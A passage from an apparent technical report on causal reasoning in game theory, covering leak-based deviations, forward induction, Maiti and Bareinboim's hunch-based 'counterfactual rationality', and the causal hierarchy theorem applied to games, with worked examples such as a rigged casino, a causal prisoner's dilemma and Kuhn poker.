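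The leak probability ε measures how far a deviation is from a post-policy intervention. If ε is 0, the other player never finds out in time, and if ε is 1, the deviation works like a public commitment, which is a pre-policy intervention. Halpern and Pass explain that adding the leak to the game as an extra variable quickly becomes complicated, because players could respond to a leak by changing their plans, the new plans could leak too, and so on. They instead use a closest-state function, as Board does, to describe where this process would settle.

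Halpern and Pass then ask what players will do if each of them is rational, believes that the others would be rational even if she switched strategies, believes that they believe the same, and so on. If a switch never affects the others' strategies or beliefs, the standard answer holds, and players may use any "rationalizable" strategy, meaning a best response to some belief about opponents who also use rationalizable strategies. If players may hold any beliefs about how others would react, we can rule out far fewer strategies. A strategy is then irrational under every belief only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. Halpern and Pass call such a strategy minimax dominated, and prove that the strategies players may use are those that remain after repeatedly deleting the minimax dominated ones.

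Suing and cooperating both survive this deletion in the firms' game. The best result of cooperating is 0, and the worst result of suing is r − p, which is negative. Daring and swerving also both survive at the crossing. In some other games, only one choice survives for each player. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 gives at most 1, while any other number gives at least 1.5, so no one names 1. Once 1 is gone, the same argument eliminates 2, and so on until only k remains.

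In most games, though, the prediction depends on what the players believe about each other's reactions. An analyst who only sees two firms cooperating can't tell whether they cooperate because each fears a leak or for some other reason. To find out, the analyst would need an experiment that changed the chance of a leak.

### Choices at moves nobody reaches

In games where players take turns, a strategy also includes what a player would do at points the game never reaches. Suppose driver 1 goes first and driver 2 sees his move. Driver 2 plans to dare whatever driver 1 does, so driver 1 swerves and gets 2 instead of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, since driver 2 gets 7 and can't do better. But if driver 1 dared, driver 2 would get 0 by following his plan and 2 by swerving. His plan is a best response only because driver 1 swerves. Bonanno (2021) makes the same point with a three-player game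 in *Rational play in games*.

The usual remedy requires players to choose rationally even at moves they don't expect to reach. At the crossing, driver 2 would then swerve if driver 1 dared, so driver 1 dares and gets 7. But rationality doesn't always determine what a player would do. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2022), the published version of Bonanno's paper, discusses an example by Andrés Perea.

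*Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* uses this example to show that two defensible ways of reasoning can predict the same outcome but imply different counterfactuals.

Player 1 can stop the game at once, for payoffs of 3 to himself and 0 to player 2. If he goes on, both players choose at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| d | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

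Backward and forward induction give different answers about what player 2 would do if player 1 went on. Backward induction treats the second stage as a game of its own. Player 2 never chooses g, because e is always better for her. Player 1 therefore prefers c to d, and player 2 chooses e, her best response to c. In forward induction, player 2 also considers what player 1 gave up. He could have had 3, and c never gives him more than 2, so if he went on he must have been aiming for the 4 from d. Player 2 therefore chooses f, her best response to d.

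Player 1 stops in either case, since going on would give him at most 2, so we could never learn from records of the game whether player 2 would have chosen e or f. An experimenter could make player 1 go on, but the result might depend on whether player 2 knew. If she knew he was forced, she could infer nothing about his plans from his going on, and the argument for f would fail. A test of forward induction therefore needs a post-policy intervention.

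Bonanno proposes leaving such questions unanswered. His models describe only the moves players actually make and the beliefs they hold when they make them. Players can disagree about a move that is never reached. In an example he takes from Fudenberg and Levine, player 1 makes his choice because he thinks player 3 would go left, and player 2 makes hers because she thinks player 3 would go right. One of them must be wrong, but neither finds out because player 3 never gets to move.

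This restriction is sensible for someone who only wants to predict how rational players will behave. It is less useful to a regulator who plans to force a player into an unfamiliar position, or to anyone who wants to know what would have happened if a player had made a mistake.

### Sorting the questions

The table below sorts some common questions about games by rung, using the crossing as an example. The sorting is this reference's own and assumes that the model includes the signal's advice. Commitments and changes to the rules are pre-policy interventions. Questions about regret and blame depend on what happened after the players chose, so adding the advice to the model doesn't generally move them down to rung two. They are easy to answer here because the drivers' actions determine the result, unlike in the smuggler's case, where responsibility depended on how the guard randomised.

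| Type of question | Example at the crossing | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting play | Driver 1 is obeying the signal and dares. What will driver 2 do? He will swerve. | One |
| Checking a deviation | Driver 1 has advice to swerve. Should he dare? No, he would average 3.5 instead of 4. | Two, or three if the model leaves out the advice |
| The value of commitment | What does driver 1 get if he publicly commits to daring? He gets 7, because driver 2 swerves. | Two |
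| Changing the rules | What if daring carries a fine of 2? Swerving is then always better, so both swerve and get 6. | Two |
| Regret | Both drivers swerved. Would driver 1 have done better by daring? Yes, he would have got 7 instead of 6. | Three |
| Blame | Both drivers ignored the signal, dared and crashed. Would they have crashed if driver 1 had swerved? No. | Three |

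## Prisoners and poker players who can act on their hunches

At the crossing, the drivers' private advice came from a device. A player's own inclinations can play the same part. If a driver feels an urge to swerve, and the urge depends on something that also affects the result, then the urge is evidence he can use. Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Rationality*, build a theory of games on this idea. Hammond and colleagues use Pearl's rungs to sort questions about a game, whereas Maiti and colleagues use them to sort ways of acting in one:

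- On rung one, a player takes the natural action, which is what she would do by inclination if she did not deliberate.
- On rung two, she overrides her inclination and sets her action herself, as in do(X = x).
- On rung three, she notes her inclination, or hunch, and then chooses in the light of it.

A rung-three action is a rule that assigns an action to each possible hunch. If a player can do only 0 or 1, she has four such rules: follow the hunch, always do 0, always do 1, or do the opposite of the hunch. The first is the natural action and the next two are ordinary interventions, so only the last is new. With three actions there are 27 rules, and 23 of them are new.

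### A casino that profits from hunches

The idea comes from an example with a single decision-maker, which Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), set in a casino with two slot machines. Without realising it, gamblers choose a machine according to whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The machines can sense both things and adjust their payouts. The four combinations are equally common, and the chances of winning are:

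| Gambler | Lights | Natural choice | Machine 1 wins | Machine 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who choose for themselves win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires at least 30%, so state inspectors pay gamblers to play a machine picked at random. These gamblers win 30% of the time on either machine, and the casino passes.

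Neither figure gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine. But if she notices that she is about to play machine 1, she must be either sober with the lights off or drunk with them blinking. Machine 2 wins with probability 0.50 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, for an average of 0.45. Likewise, when she is about to play machine 2, machine 1 wins with an average probability of 0.45. By always doing the opposite of her hunch, she wins three times as often as she would by following it.

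Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose that a player whose natural choice is x should pick the action a that maximises E[Y_{X=a} | X = x]. With two machines, we can calculate the 0.45 from the 0.15 and the 0.30, as the hospital could calculate its 0.82. This doesn't work with more machines, so they suggest an experiment now called counterfactual randomisation. The experimenter stops each gambler just before she plays, records the machine she was about to choose, and assigns her a machine at random. Comparing the results among gamblers who intended to play the same machine shows which machine that group should play.

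The inspectors lost this information in their trial because they never asked the gamblers which machines they had intended to play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a standard learning algorithm has the same problem. It compares only the machines' overall averages, which are tied, so its losses relative to the best play grow in proportion to the number of plays.

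Counterfactual randomisation is not always possible. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) notes that in medicine, overruling a patient's or doctor's inclination is often impossible or unethical. Bareinboim and colleagues, in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, treat this as a trade-off between the best result and the person's autonomy. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the hunch. Maiti and colleagues use the last choice a player settles on before acting, however often she has changed her mind. But if a gambler has learned to reverse her first impulse, an experimenter who stops her too late will record the reversed choice.

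The casino in this example has fixed payouts, so it isn't a player. A real casino would soon notice if gamblers began to win 45% of the time, and it could swap the payouts. In a game, the value of acting on a hunch depends on how the other players respond.

### Two prisoners with hidden circumstances

Maiti and colleagues' main example is a prisoner's dilemma with hidden circumstances. Cooperating here means staying silent, and defecting means betraying the other prisoner. Each prisoner's own circumstances, such as the quality of the defence lawyer, are adverse with probability 0.6 and favourable otherwise, independently of the other's. The prisoners can't observe these circumstances, but they affect the sentences. The payoffs are as follows, with prisoner 1's first:

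| Prisoner 1 | Prisoner 2 adverse, cooperates | Prisoner 2 favourable, cooperates | Prisoner 2 adverse, defects | Prisoner 2 favourable, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse, cooperates | −1.4, −1.4 | −1, −1 | −14, 0 | −8, 0 |
| Favourable, cooperates | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Adverse, defects | 0, −14 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −8 |
| Favourable, defects | 0, −8 | −3, 0 | −8, 0 | 0, 0 |

A prisoner who ignores her hunches can only average over the circumstances. If both cooperate, for example, each expects 0.36 × (−1.4) + 0.48 × (−1) + 0.16 × 0, or about −1.0. The other averages complete an ordinary prisoner's dilemma:

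| | Prisoner 2 cooperates | Prisoner 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner 1 cooperates | −1.0, −1.0 | −7.0, −0.5 |
| Prisoner 1 defects | −0.5, −7.0 | −1.9, −1.9 |

Defecting is better whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium gives each prisoner −1.9.

Two environments can differ only in the prisoners' hunches. In the first, the prisoners read their situations well, so they feel inclined to cooperate when their circumstances are favourable and to defect when they are adverse. In the second, they misread their situations and feel inclined to do the reverse. The table of averages is the same in both environments because it shows averages for prisoners who ignore their hunches.

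If both prisoners follow their hunches, each always gets 0 in the first environment. In the second, both cooperate in adverse circumstances with probability 0.36 and get −1.4 each. With probability 0.24, prisoner 1 cooperates in adverse circumstances while prisoner 2 defects in favourable ones, and prisoner 1 gets −8. Each prisoner's average payoff is about −2.4. Following hunches is therefore better than the Nash equilibrium in the first environment and worse in the second. The prisoners can learn which environment they are in from records of people following their hunches, but not from a trial that assigns actions at random.

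Prisoners on rung three can do well even when their hunches are bad. These are the payoffs in the second environment:

| Prisoner 1 | Prisoner 2 follows hunch | Prisoner 2 cooperates | Prisoner 2 defects | Prisoner 2 does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows hunch | −2.4, −2.4 | −1.2, −2.7 | −8.9, 0 | −7.7, −0.2 |
| Cooperates | −2.7, −1.2 | −1.0, −1.0 | −7.0, −0.5 | −5.3, −0.2 |
| Defects | 0, −8.9 | −0.5, −7.0 | −1.9, −1.9 | −2.4, 0 |
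| Does the opposite | −0.2, −7.7 | −0.2, −5.3 | 0, −2.4 | 0, 0 |

Maiti and colleagues describe how the prisoners might move through this table. Both begin by following their hunches. Prisoner 1 starts to deliberate and defects, and prisoner 2 does the same, leaving each with −1.9. Prisoner 2 then realises that his hunches are reliably wrong and does the opposite, so he gets 0 and prisoner 1 gets −2.4. Finally, prisoner 1 also starts doing the opposite of his hunches, and both get 0. Maiti and colleagues also simulated this with two learning programs, moving one of them up a rung every 20,000 steps, and the payoffs changed as the table predicts.

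The last cell is the only Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Defecting is better than following the hunch whatever the other prisoner does, so neither will follow. Once we rule out following, doing the opposite is always the best choice. In the first environment, "follow" and "do the opposite" trade places, so both prisoners follow their hunches and again get 0. Using hunches removes the dilemma in both environments.

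### Choosing a rung

Having more options can also hurt a player. Maiti and colleagues give an example in which player 1 may use any rule on rung three, but player 2 can only follow his hunch or override it. Each player's two overriding actions have the same payoffs, so the table shows them together:

| | Player 2 follows hunch | Player 2 overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows hunch | −2, 2 | −2, −2 |
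| Player 1 overrides it | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Player 1 does the opposite | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If player 1 could not do the opposite of her hunch, she would override it. Player 2 would then follow his hunch, and both would get 0. But when she can do the opposite, doing so is her best choice whatever player 2 does. He expects this and overrides his hunch, so both get −1.

For this reason, Maiti and colleagues let players choose a rung before they choose an action. They first define a causal normal-form game. It consists of a structural causal model with action and reward variables for each player, a reward function for each player, and the ways of acting open to each. The rung-choosing game then works as follows:

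1. Each player chooses natural actions only, interventions only, both of these, or every rule on rung three, as far as the game permits.
2. The payoffs for these choices are the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the original game when each player is limited to the chosen ways of acting.
3. We find a Nash equilibrium of this rung-choosing game, and let each player keep only the ways of acting that it uses.
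4. A Nash equilibrium of the original game with those limits is a causal Nash equilibrium.

At least one equilibrium always exists, since both stages are finite games. In the causal prisoner's dilemma, both players choose rung three. In the last example, Maiti and colleagues conclude that player 1 should choose rung two and "forget" rung three, so that both players get 0.

This advice works only if player 1 can bind herself and player 2 knows it. Once player 2 is following his hunch, she could get 2 instead of 0 by doing the opposite of her own hunch. She is like the firm that gained by committing to a hiring rule it would have preferred to break. Choosing a rung in this theory is therefore a public commitment, or a pre-policy intervention on one's own way of acting.

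The example has a second causal Nash equilibrium, by this report's own calculation. In it, player 1 chooses rung three, player 2 chooses interventions only, and both get −1. Neither can gain by switching alone, because any other choice would give player 1 −1.5 or −2 and player 2 at most −1. The definition therefore allows the result that player 1 was supposed to avoid. It is also ambiguous when one of the limited games has several equilibria with different payoffs, because the modeller has to decide which payoffs to enter in the rung-choosing game.

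### What the dominance results prove

The machine-learning conference ICML lists the work for 2026 as *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*. According to its abstract, strategies based on counterfactual rationality "dominate strategies based on standard game theory". This could mean that using hunches improves a player's best response, or that it improves what players get in equilibrium.

Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Sequential Causal Games* that, against any fixed strategies of the other players, a player's best response on rung three is at least as good as their best response on rung two. This holds because the rules on rung three include all the interventions on rung two.

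The equilibrium theorem, which also appears in the 2025 report, is weaker than the abstract suggests. Under the theorem, if the rung-choosing game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, no player at that equilibrium can gain by switching to another rung while the others keep theirs. This is true by the definition of an equilibrium, and the proof consists of noting that. The theorem doesn't compare a causal Nash equilibrium with the Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

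Acting on hunches removed the prisoners' dilemma, but it creates one in an invented game between two spies. Each spy tries to guess which of two safes holds the other side's plans. A correct guess adds 1 to the guesser's payoff and subtracts 3 from the other's. Each spy's hunch is always right, and the positions of the two sets of plans are independent. If both spies ignore their hunches, each is right half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. A spy who starts to follow her hunches gains 0.5 whatever the other does, so both will follow them and get 1 − 3 = −2 each. This is a causal Nash equilibrium, and neither spy can gain by changing rung, yet both would be better off in the ordinary equilibrium.

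### Poker tells and repeated dilemmas

*Sequential Causal Games* extends the theory to games with several moves, in which a player can use a hunch at each move along with whatever she has observed. Maiti and Bareinboim test it on Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. After a single round of betting, the higher card wins if nobody has folded.

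In their version, players give away information through body language. A player's hunch about the opponent's card is right 80% of the time and otherwise points to the other card the opponent might have. If she has the queen and her opponent has the jack, her natural inclination is to bet 80% of the time and fold the rest. One player can act on these hunches, while the other follows an equilibrium strategy of ordinary Kuhn poker. When the players take turns going first, the player with hunches wins on average. Maiti and Bareinboim show the size of the winnings only in a chart of cumulative rewards.

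This report's own calculation shows where such winnings come from. A player with the queen faces a bet of one chip. She loses 1 if she folds. If she calls, she wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. In the usual equilibrium, one in four of these bets is a bluff with the jack, so calling averages −1, the same as folding. Suppose she has a hunch about her opponent's card that is right 80% of the time, and she calls only when she guesses jack. She guesses jack in 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% of cases and is right in four-sevenths of those, so calling then gains her 2/7 of a chip on average. She folds in the other 65%. Her overall average is 0.35 × 2/7 − 0.65 = −0.55, so the hunch raises her average by 0.45 chips each time she faces this bet.

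The test therefore shows that reading an opponent's cards helps when the opponent plays as if nobody could. An opponent who knew about the leak would bluff less often or try to hide the signs. The test doesn't include such an opponent, so it supports the theorem about best responses but provides little evidence about equilibrium.

The second test repeats the causal prisoner's dilemma many times, with new circumstances in each round. One of the strategies is tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. The average payoffs per round are:

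| Player 1 | Player 2 | Good hunches | Bad hunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | −1.0, −1.0 | −1.0, −1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | −1.9, −1.9 | −1.9, −1.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | Follows hunches | −3.56, −0.08 | −1.56, −4.28 |
| Always defects | Follows hunches | −2.4, 0 | 0, −8.9 |

When player 2's hunches are good, he defects whenever his circumstances are adverse, which is 60% of the time. Player 1 copies him one round late, so she also defects 60% of the time, but her choices don't depend on anyone's current circumstances. She averages −2.4 when she defects and −5.3 when she cooperates, so her overall average is 0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.4 × (−5.3) = −3.56. When player 2's hunches are bad, he can get the same results by acting against them, as the players in Maiti and Bareinboim's simulations do.

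Tit-for-tat does badly here because it relies on the other player to respond to rewards and punishments, which a player who acts on hunches alone doesn't do. Always defecting, another strategy that ignores hunches, loses less. As in poker, only one player has access to useful information. If player 1 also used her hunches well, both players would get 0 in every round.

### Learning to use hunches

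So far we have assumed that the players know all the payoffs. Learning them is difficult because a player can notice her own hunches but not the other player's. Maiti and colleagues give a method for two players who both take part in counterfactual randomisation.

When a prisoner in the environment with bad hunches feels inclined to cooperate and both prisoners happen to cooperate, her payoff is −1.4 about 60% of the time and −1 the rest, depending on which of two hunches the other prisoner has. By sorting her records this way for each pair of actions, she can build the whole table of payoffs. She won't know which of his hunches is which, but swapping their labels doesn't change her best choices or payoffs. The method works only if his two hunches differ in frequency, because otherwise she couldn't match the groups from one pair of actions with those from another.

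*Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this to games with a changing state, such as the positions of several robots. In a causal Markov game, each player sees the current state, has a hunch and chooses an action. Hidden factors influence the hunches and can also affect the rewards and the next state. Each player's strategy may depend on the state and on that player's own hunch.

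Maiti and Bareinboim propose two learning algorithms. The first requires every player's hunch to be revealed after each step. They prove that it finds an approximate equilibrium and bound the number of rounds it needs. This bound is larger than the usual one for games without hunches by a factor equal to the square of the number of joint actions, which is 16 for two players with two actions each. The second algorithm works without access to the other player's hunches and sorts the records much as the prisoner did. It works only for two players, and is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only as the amount of data grows without limit. They report that players who used hunches did better than players who didn't in the repeated dilemma and in a simulated world with wind.

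The paper redefines "causal Nash equilibrium" and drops the stage in which players choose a rung. A set of strategies now qualifies if no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, including those that use hunches. Under this definition, player 1 in the earlier example can't give up rung three, and the outcome in which both players get 0 is not an equilibrium. The new definition is closer to the ordinary one and doesn't require players to commit to a rung, but it loses the 2025 report's remedy for having too many options.

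### A study that found no gain

In *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, Thumm (2026) tested the 2025 theory in games where one player leads and another follows. In the standard solution, a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses first and expects the follower to give the best response. Thumm also let both players choose a rung of the causal hierarchy. He ran 50 randomly generated games, with two to five actions per player and hunches of varying quality. He ran another 50 games of five types designed to favour causal reasoning, including a prisoner's dilemma. In all 100, the players' total payoff was exactly the same as in the Stackelberg equilibrium. Leaders followed their instincts in 96% of cases, but took the same actions they would have taken by deliberating.

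Thumm explains that a follower responds only to what the leader does, regardless of how the leader chose it. A leader with good instincts takes the same action they would have chosen by deliberating, and a rational leader ignores poor instincts. He concludes that causal reasoning cannot bring gains in any equilibrium where players give best responses to each other, and that models of AI agents need another concept. He answers the objection that he has assumed what he set out to prove by saying that this is the point.

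His explanation holds for the instincts he describes, which guide a player more or less reliably to an action that deliberation would find anyway. But the prisoners' hunches carry information about hidden circumstances that deliberation alone can't supply, and the best action changes with those circumstances. In the equilibrium where the prisoners use their hunches, both play best responses and get 0 instead of −1.9.

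The fact that Thumm's players move in turn doesn't matter either. Suppose prisoner 1 chooses first and prisoner 2 sees her choice. (The calculation is again this report's own.) Without hunches, prisoner 2 defects whatever she does, so she defects too and both get −1.9. With good hunches, she defects when her circumstances are adverse and cooperates when they are favourable. Prisoner 2's best response is to follow his own hunch, and both always get 0. No payoff in the game is above 0, so neither can do better. Hunches therefore raise both players' payoffs in an equilibrium of this leader-follower game, so Thumm's general conclusion doesn't follow from his simulations. The simulations do show that adding the choice of a rung to a game achieves nothing by itself.

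### Is a hunch more than a private signal?

If hunches help because they carry information, we may not need a new theory. Game theorists already have Bayesian games, in which each player has private information, called a type, and chooses a strategy that depends on it. A player on rung three seems to do the same with a hunch.

This objection dates back to the paper that introduced the casino example, *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, a reviewer wrote that if we can measure a gambler's intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a standard problem in which the learner sees some relevant information before each choice. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that a learner could treat the intention as such information, and called this the essence of their proposal. They claimed that the distinction between intended and executed actions was new,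 as was their way of using it to learn from records of ordinary behaviour. Such records are easy to obtain, and when there are only two actions, they don't need to include the intentions.

Later work also supports the objection. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) connects a strategy based on hunches to an intervention in a related causal graph. As with the drivers' advice, giving the hunch its own variable can move the question from rung three to rung two. The first learning algorithm for causal Markov games finds equilibria by solving a Bayesian game in which each player's type is her hunch.

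The same translation works for the prisoners. In both environments, a prisoner who knows how reliable her hunches are can work out her own circumstances exactly, so the game on rung three is an ordinary game in which each prisoner has that information. In equilibrium, she defects when her circumstances are adverse and cooperates when they are favourable. The improvement from −1.9 to 0 is the value of knowing them. In poker, the gain also comes from information, which the opponent's body language reveals.

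Maiti and colleagues maintain that hunches and information are distinct, and that a game can contain both. Their example resembles the earlier choice between boxing and the opera. A couple get 2 and 1 if they meet at the ballet, 1 and 2 if they meet at a football match, and nothing if they miss each other. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each averages 2/3, though the report prints 0.75. Suppose advertisements influence them both without their noticing, so that they always prefer the same outing, with either equally likely. If both follow their hunches, they average 1.5 each. Neither can gain by changing, since someone who insists on a favourite outing meets the other only half the time and averages 1.

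The couple could get the same result by tossing a coin that both can see, but Maiti and colleagues point out three differences. A player automatically observes the coin, but not her hunch. A hunch is always one of the available actions, whereas a signal can be anything. And the couple would have to agree in advance on what heads means, but they need no agreement to follow their hunches.

The last two differences hold only for some signals. The device at the crossing also recommended one of the available actions, and the drivers didn't have to agree on what its recommendation meant. The first difference matters more, but mainly on rung one, where a player can act on a hunch without being aware of it. A player on rung three has noticed her hunch and can use it like any other signal. An ordinary game can still include the rung-one case as an extra action, "do what comes naturally", as the larger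 table for the prisoners does.

Maiti and colleagues prove that an ordinary game's payoff table doesn't determine the payoff of that extra action, as the two environments illustrate. A structural causal model connects the natural action to the same hidden circumstances that affect the payoffs. It also shows which data we would need to work out the missing payoff, either records of natural behaviour or a trial that notes people's intentions. This is a good reason to use the approach when advising people whose instincts we don't fully understand.

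Maiti and colleagues give the example of a law against police officers shooting. An officer faces an armed suspect, who is a criminal with probability 0.1, and each must decide at once whether to shoot. They calculate that an officer who never shoots has an expected payoff of −0.2. Well-trained officers who follow their instincts get −0.11, and badly trained ones get −0.99. The law would therefore do harm when officers are well trained and good when they are badly trained, but an ordinary analysis would recommend it in both cases.

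The point about training is sound, but the numbers depend on criminals always shooting. With the payoffs in the report, a criminal who knows that the officer won't shoot gets 1 by holding fire and −1 by shooting, so he holds fire. A publicly known law then no longer does harm, because the officer's payoff is −0.10, slightly better than the −0.11 of well-trained officers.

Maiti and colleagues also criticise the structural causal games of Hammond and colleagues, which require each variable to have its own background variable, independent of the others. This rules out a hidden factor that affects both a player's action and her payoff, as drunkenness does in the casino. Maiti and colleagues argue that the assumption fits players who know why they act as they do, but not players who act on impulse.

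The restriction is real, but a modeller can often work around it. We can represent each prisoner's circumstances in a structural causal game as a chance variable that nobody observes, with arrows to the payoffs and to a second chance variable for the hunch. An arrow from the hunch to the decision then lets the prisoner act on the hunch. The background variables are still independent, and the best responses are the same as on rung three.

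Hammond and colleagues' framework requires the modeller to include the hidden circumstances in the graph. Maiti and colleagues begin with an equation for what the player would naturally do, and can leave its causes unspecified as long as there are data on natural behaviour. Their 2025 framework can therefore include the couple's shared hunches without anyone having to identify the advertisements that cause them. But causal Markov games can't represent the hunches this way, because they require the players' hunches to be independent once we know the state. To include the couple, we would have to make the advertisements part of the state, where both players could see them.

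## The causal hierarchy theorem applied to games

In some of the games above, complete records of play did not determine the effect of an intervention, and in others experiments did not determine a counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that such gaps are normal in structural causal models without players. Games might be different, because best responses link parts of a model that could otherwise vary independently.

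### Collapse

A higher rung collapses to a lower one if knowing everything about a model on the lower rung settles everything on the higher rung too. More exactly, every model that has the same observed variables as the true model and agrees with it on the lower rung must also agree with it on the higher one. If rung two collapsed to rung one, we could work out the effect of every intervention from observational data, and if rung three collapsed to rung two, we could answer every counterfactual question from experiments.

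The causal hierarchy can collapse in some models, so that experiments are enough to answer counterfactual questions. For example, let X be a fair coin and let Y copy it. Experiments show that Y always takes the value we give X. Since this holds in every case, we know what Y would have been in each case if X had been different.

According to the theorem, the models in which any collapse happens have measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution is zero.

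The hospital example shows what it means to draw a model at random. Suppose the hospital records only treatment and recovery. Each patient is either treated or not, and belongs to one of four types: those who recover either way, neither way, only with treatment, or only without it. That makes eight groups, and a model is a list of their shares. The shares add up to 1, so seven can vary freely. By this report's count, the records fix three numbers and trials of both options fix two more, which leaves two undetermined.

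Among untreated patients, 68% recovered and 82% would have recovered with treatment. Treatment would therefore have helped at least 14% of them, and at most the 32% who did not recover. So the chance that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment is between about 0.44 (0.14/0.32) and 1. The model with one die gives the bottom of this range, and the model with two dice gives 0.70. The range would shrink to a single number only if one of the two recovery rates were exactly 0% or 100%, and a model drawn at random meets that condition with probability zero.

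### How the proof works

In the first half of the proof, Bareinboim and colleagues show that rung two never collapses to rung one, even in exceptional models. If the true model contains any dependence between variables, they build a second model that produces the same records, but in which one background variable determines every observed variable and no observed variable affects another. If the true model has no such dependence, they add an effect that doesn't show in the records.

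One of their examples has an effect hidden in this way. In the first model, treatment and recovery are independent, each with probability 1/2, and the treatment does nothing. The second model has two background coins. Patients take the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose coins land tails and then heads, but they never take it because their coins don't match. Both models produce the same records, but in the second, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

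For the second part, we need two models that agree in every experiment but differ on a counterfactual. Suppose half of all patients recover with or without treatment and the other half never recover. Now move a small share ε of patients out of each half and split them into two equal groups, one that the treatment helps and one that it harms. The help and harm cancel out in any trial, but some patients would now recover only with treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a similar change works in any model where at least some relationship between variables is uncertain, which is true of almost every model.

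Whether a set of models has measure zero depends on the measure chosen, and some statisticians object to measure-zero claims for that reason. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give a version of the theorem based on what data can verify. A hypothesis is verifiable in their sense if some series of statistical tests rarely accepts it when it is false and is sure to accept it in the long run when it is true. Verifiable hypotheses correspond exactly to the open sets of a certain topology, which describes mathematically which models are close to each other.

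Ibeling and Icard prove that the cases in which rung three collapses to rung two form a "meager" set, which has so many holes that it contains no open set. So no test could verify that we are in such a case, even if we could run every experiment as often as we liked. Nor could a test verify any assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments. Their proof uses the slack we found in the hospital, where some but not all untreated patients recovered, and some but not all would have recovered with treatment. The result holds even if the analyst knows the order in which the variables take their values.

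### What a known graph adds

The theorem assumes no knowledge of the causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it doesn't make causal inference impossible, and that much of the field studies which extra assumptions are enough to allow it.

A known graph can close the whole gap between rungs one and two. Suppose the variables have no hidden common causes, and every relevant combination of values occurs in the records. Then

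P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i)

where the product includes every variable except those we intervene on, and pa_i stands for the values of variable i's parents. If the hospital recorded severity, for example, it could use this formula to find the recovery rate for treating everybody without a trial.

If there are hidden common causes, the graph and the records may not be enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models with the same graph and the same records, but setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

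Someone who models a game usually knows much of the graph, since the rules specify who moves when and what each player sees. We should therefore ask whether records and the graph together determine the effects of interventions, and what the assumption of best responses adds. Asking about records alone isn't very informative, because they never determine these effects in any model.

### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

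The causal hierarchy theorem is a claim about almost all structural causal models, so its conclusion could still be false at every equilibrium of a game. Once the players have fixed their strategies, a structural causal game is an ordinary structural causal model, but equilibrium strategies are rare among all the strategies that players could use. In the smuggler game, a full set of strategies consists of five probabilities: that the smuggler goes north, that he carries contraband on each road, and that the guard inspects him on each road. In every equilibrium, at least three of these have exact values, such as 1/2, so a set of strategies drawn at random has zero probability of being an equilibrium.

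To apply the theorem to equilibria, we have to draw the payoffs and the probabilities of chance events at random and then see how the players respond. Restated this way, the theorem's second half is false for some games. This argument is the report's own. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a player always gains 1 by defecting and nothing depends on chance. Both players defect. If an experimenter makes one of them cooperate without the other knowing, the result is certain, as it was when one coin copied another. We can therefore work out every counterfactual about the players from experiments of this kind, so rung three collapses to rung two. Defecting is still the better choice if each payoff changes by less than 1/2, so the games where this happens do not have measure zero.

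Interventions that players know about raise another difficulty. The theorem assumes that the equations have an order, so that each variable has a unique value. The actions and payoffs in a game have such an order, but the strategies may depend on each other in a loop, and a player may be indifferent between several strategies. Hammond and colleagues describe the result as a relational model with cycles, which the theorem doesn't cover.

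In an ordinary causal model, the equations and probabilities together determine the answer to every causal question. In a game, even a complete description may leave a set of answers, one for each equilibrium, so we also have to define what it means for data to settle a question. It could mean that lower-rung data determine the whole set, or that data from the equilibrium the players are actually in determine the answer for that equilibrium. An analyst who wants to predict the effect of a real policy usually needs the answer for the actual equilibrium.

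### From records of play to interventions

Suppose an analyst knows the graph and the payoffs of the job-market game, and has complete records, including each worker's type, from the equilibrium in which no one goes to university. The firm never meets a graduate in this equilibrium, so the records are the same whatever the probability q that it would hire one. The analyst therefore cannot determine the expected payoff of a worker whom the government secretly sends to university, which this report calculates as 5q − 1.5.

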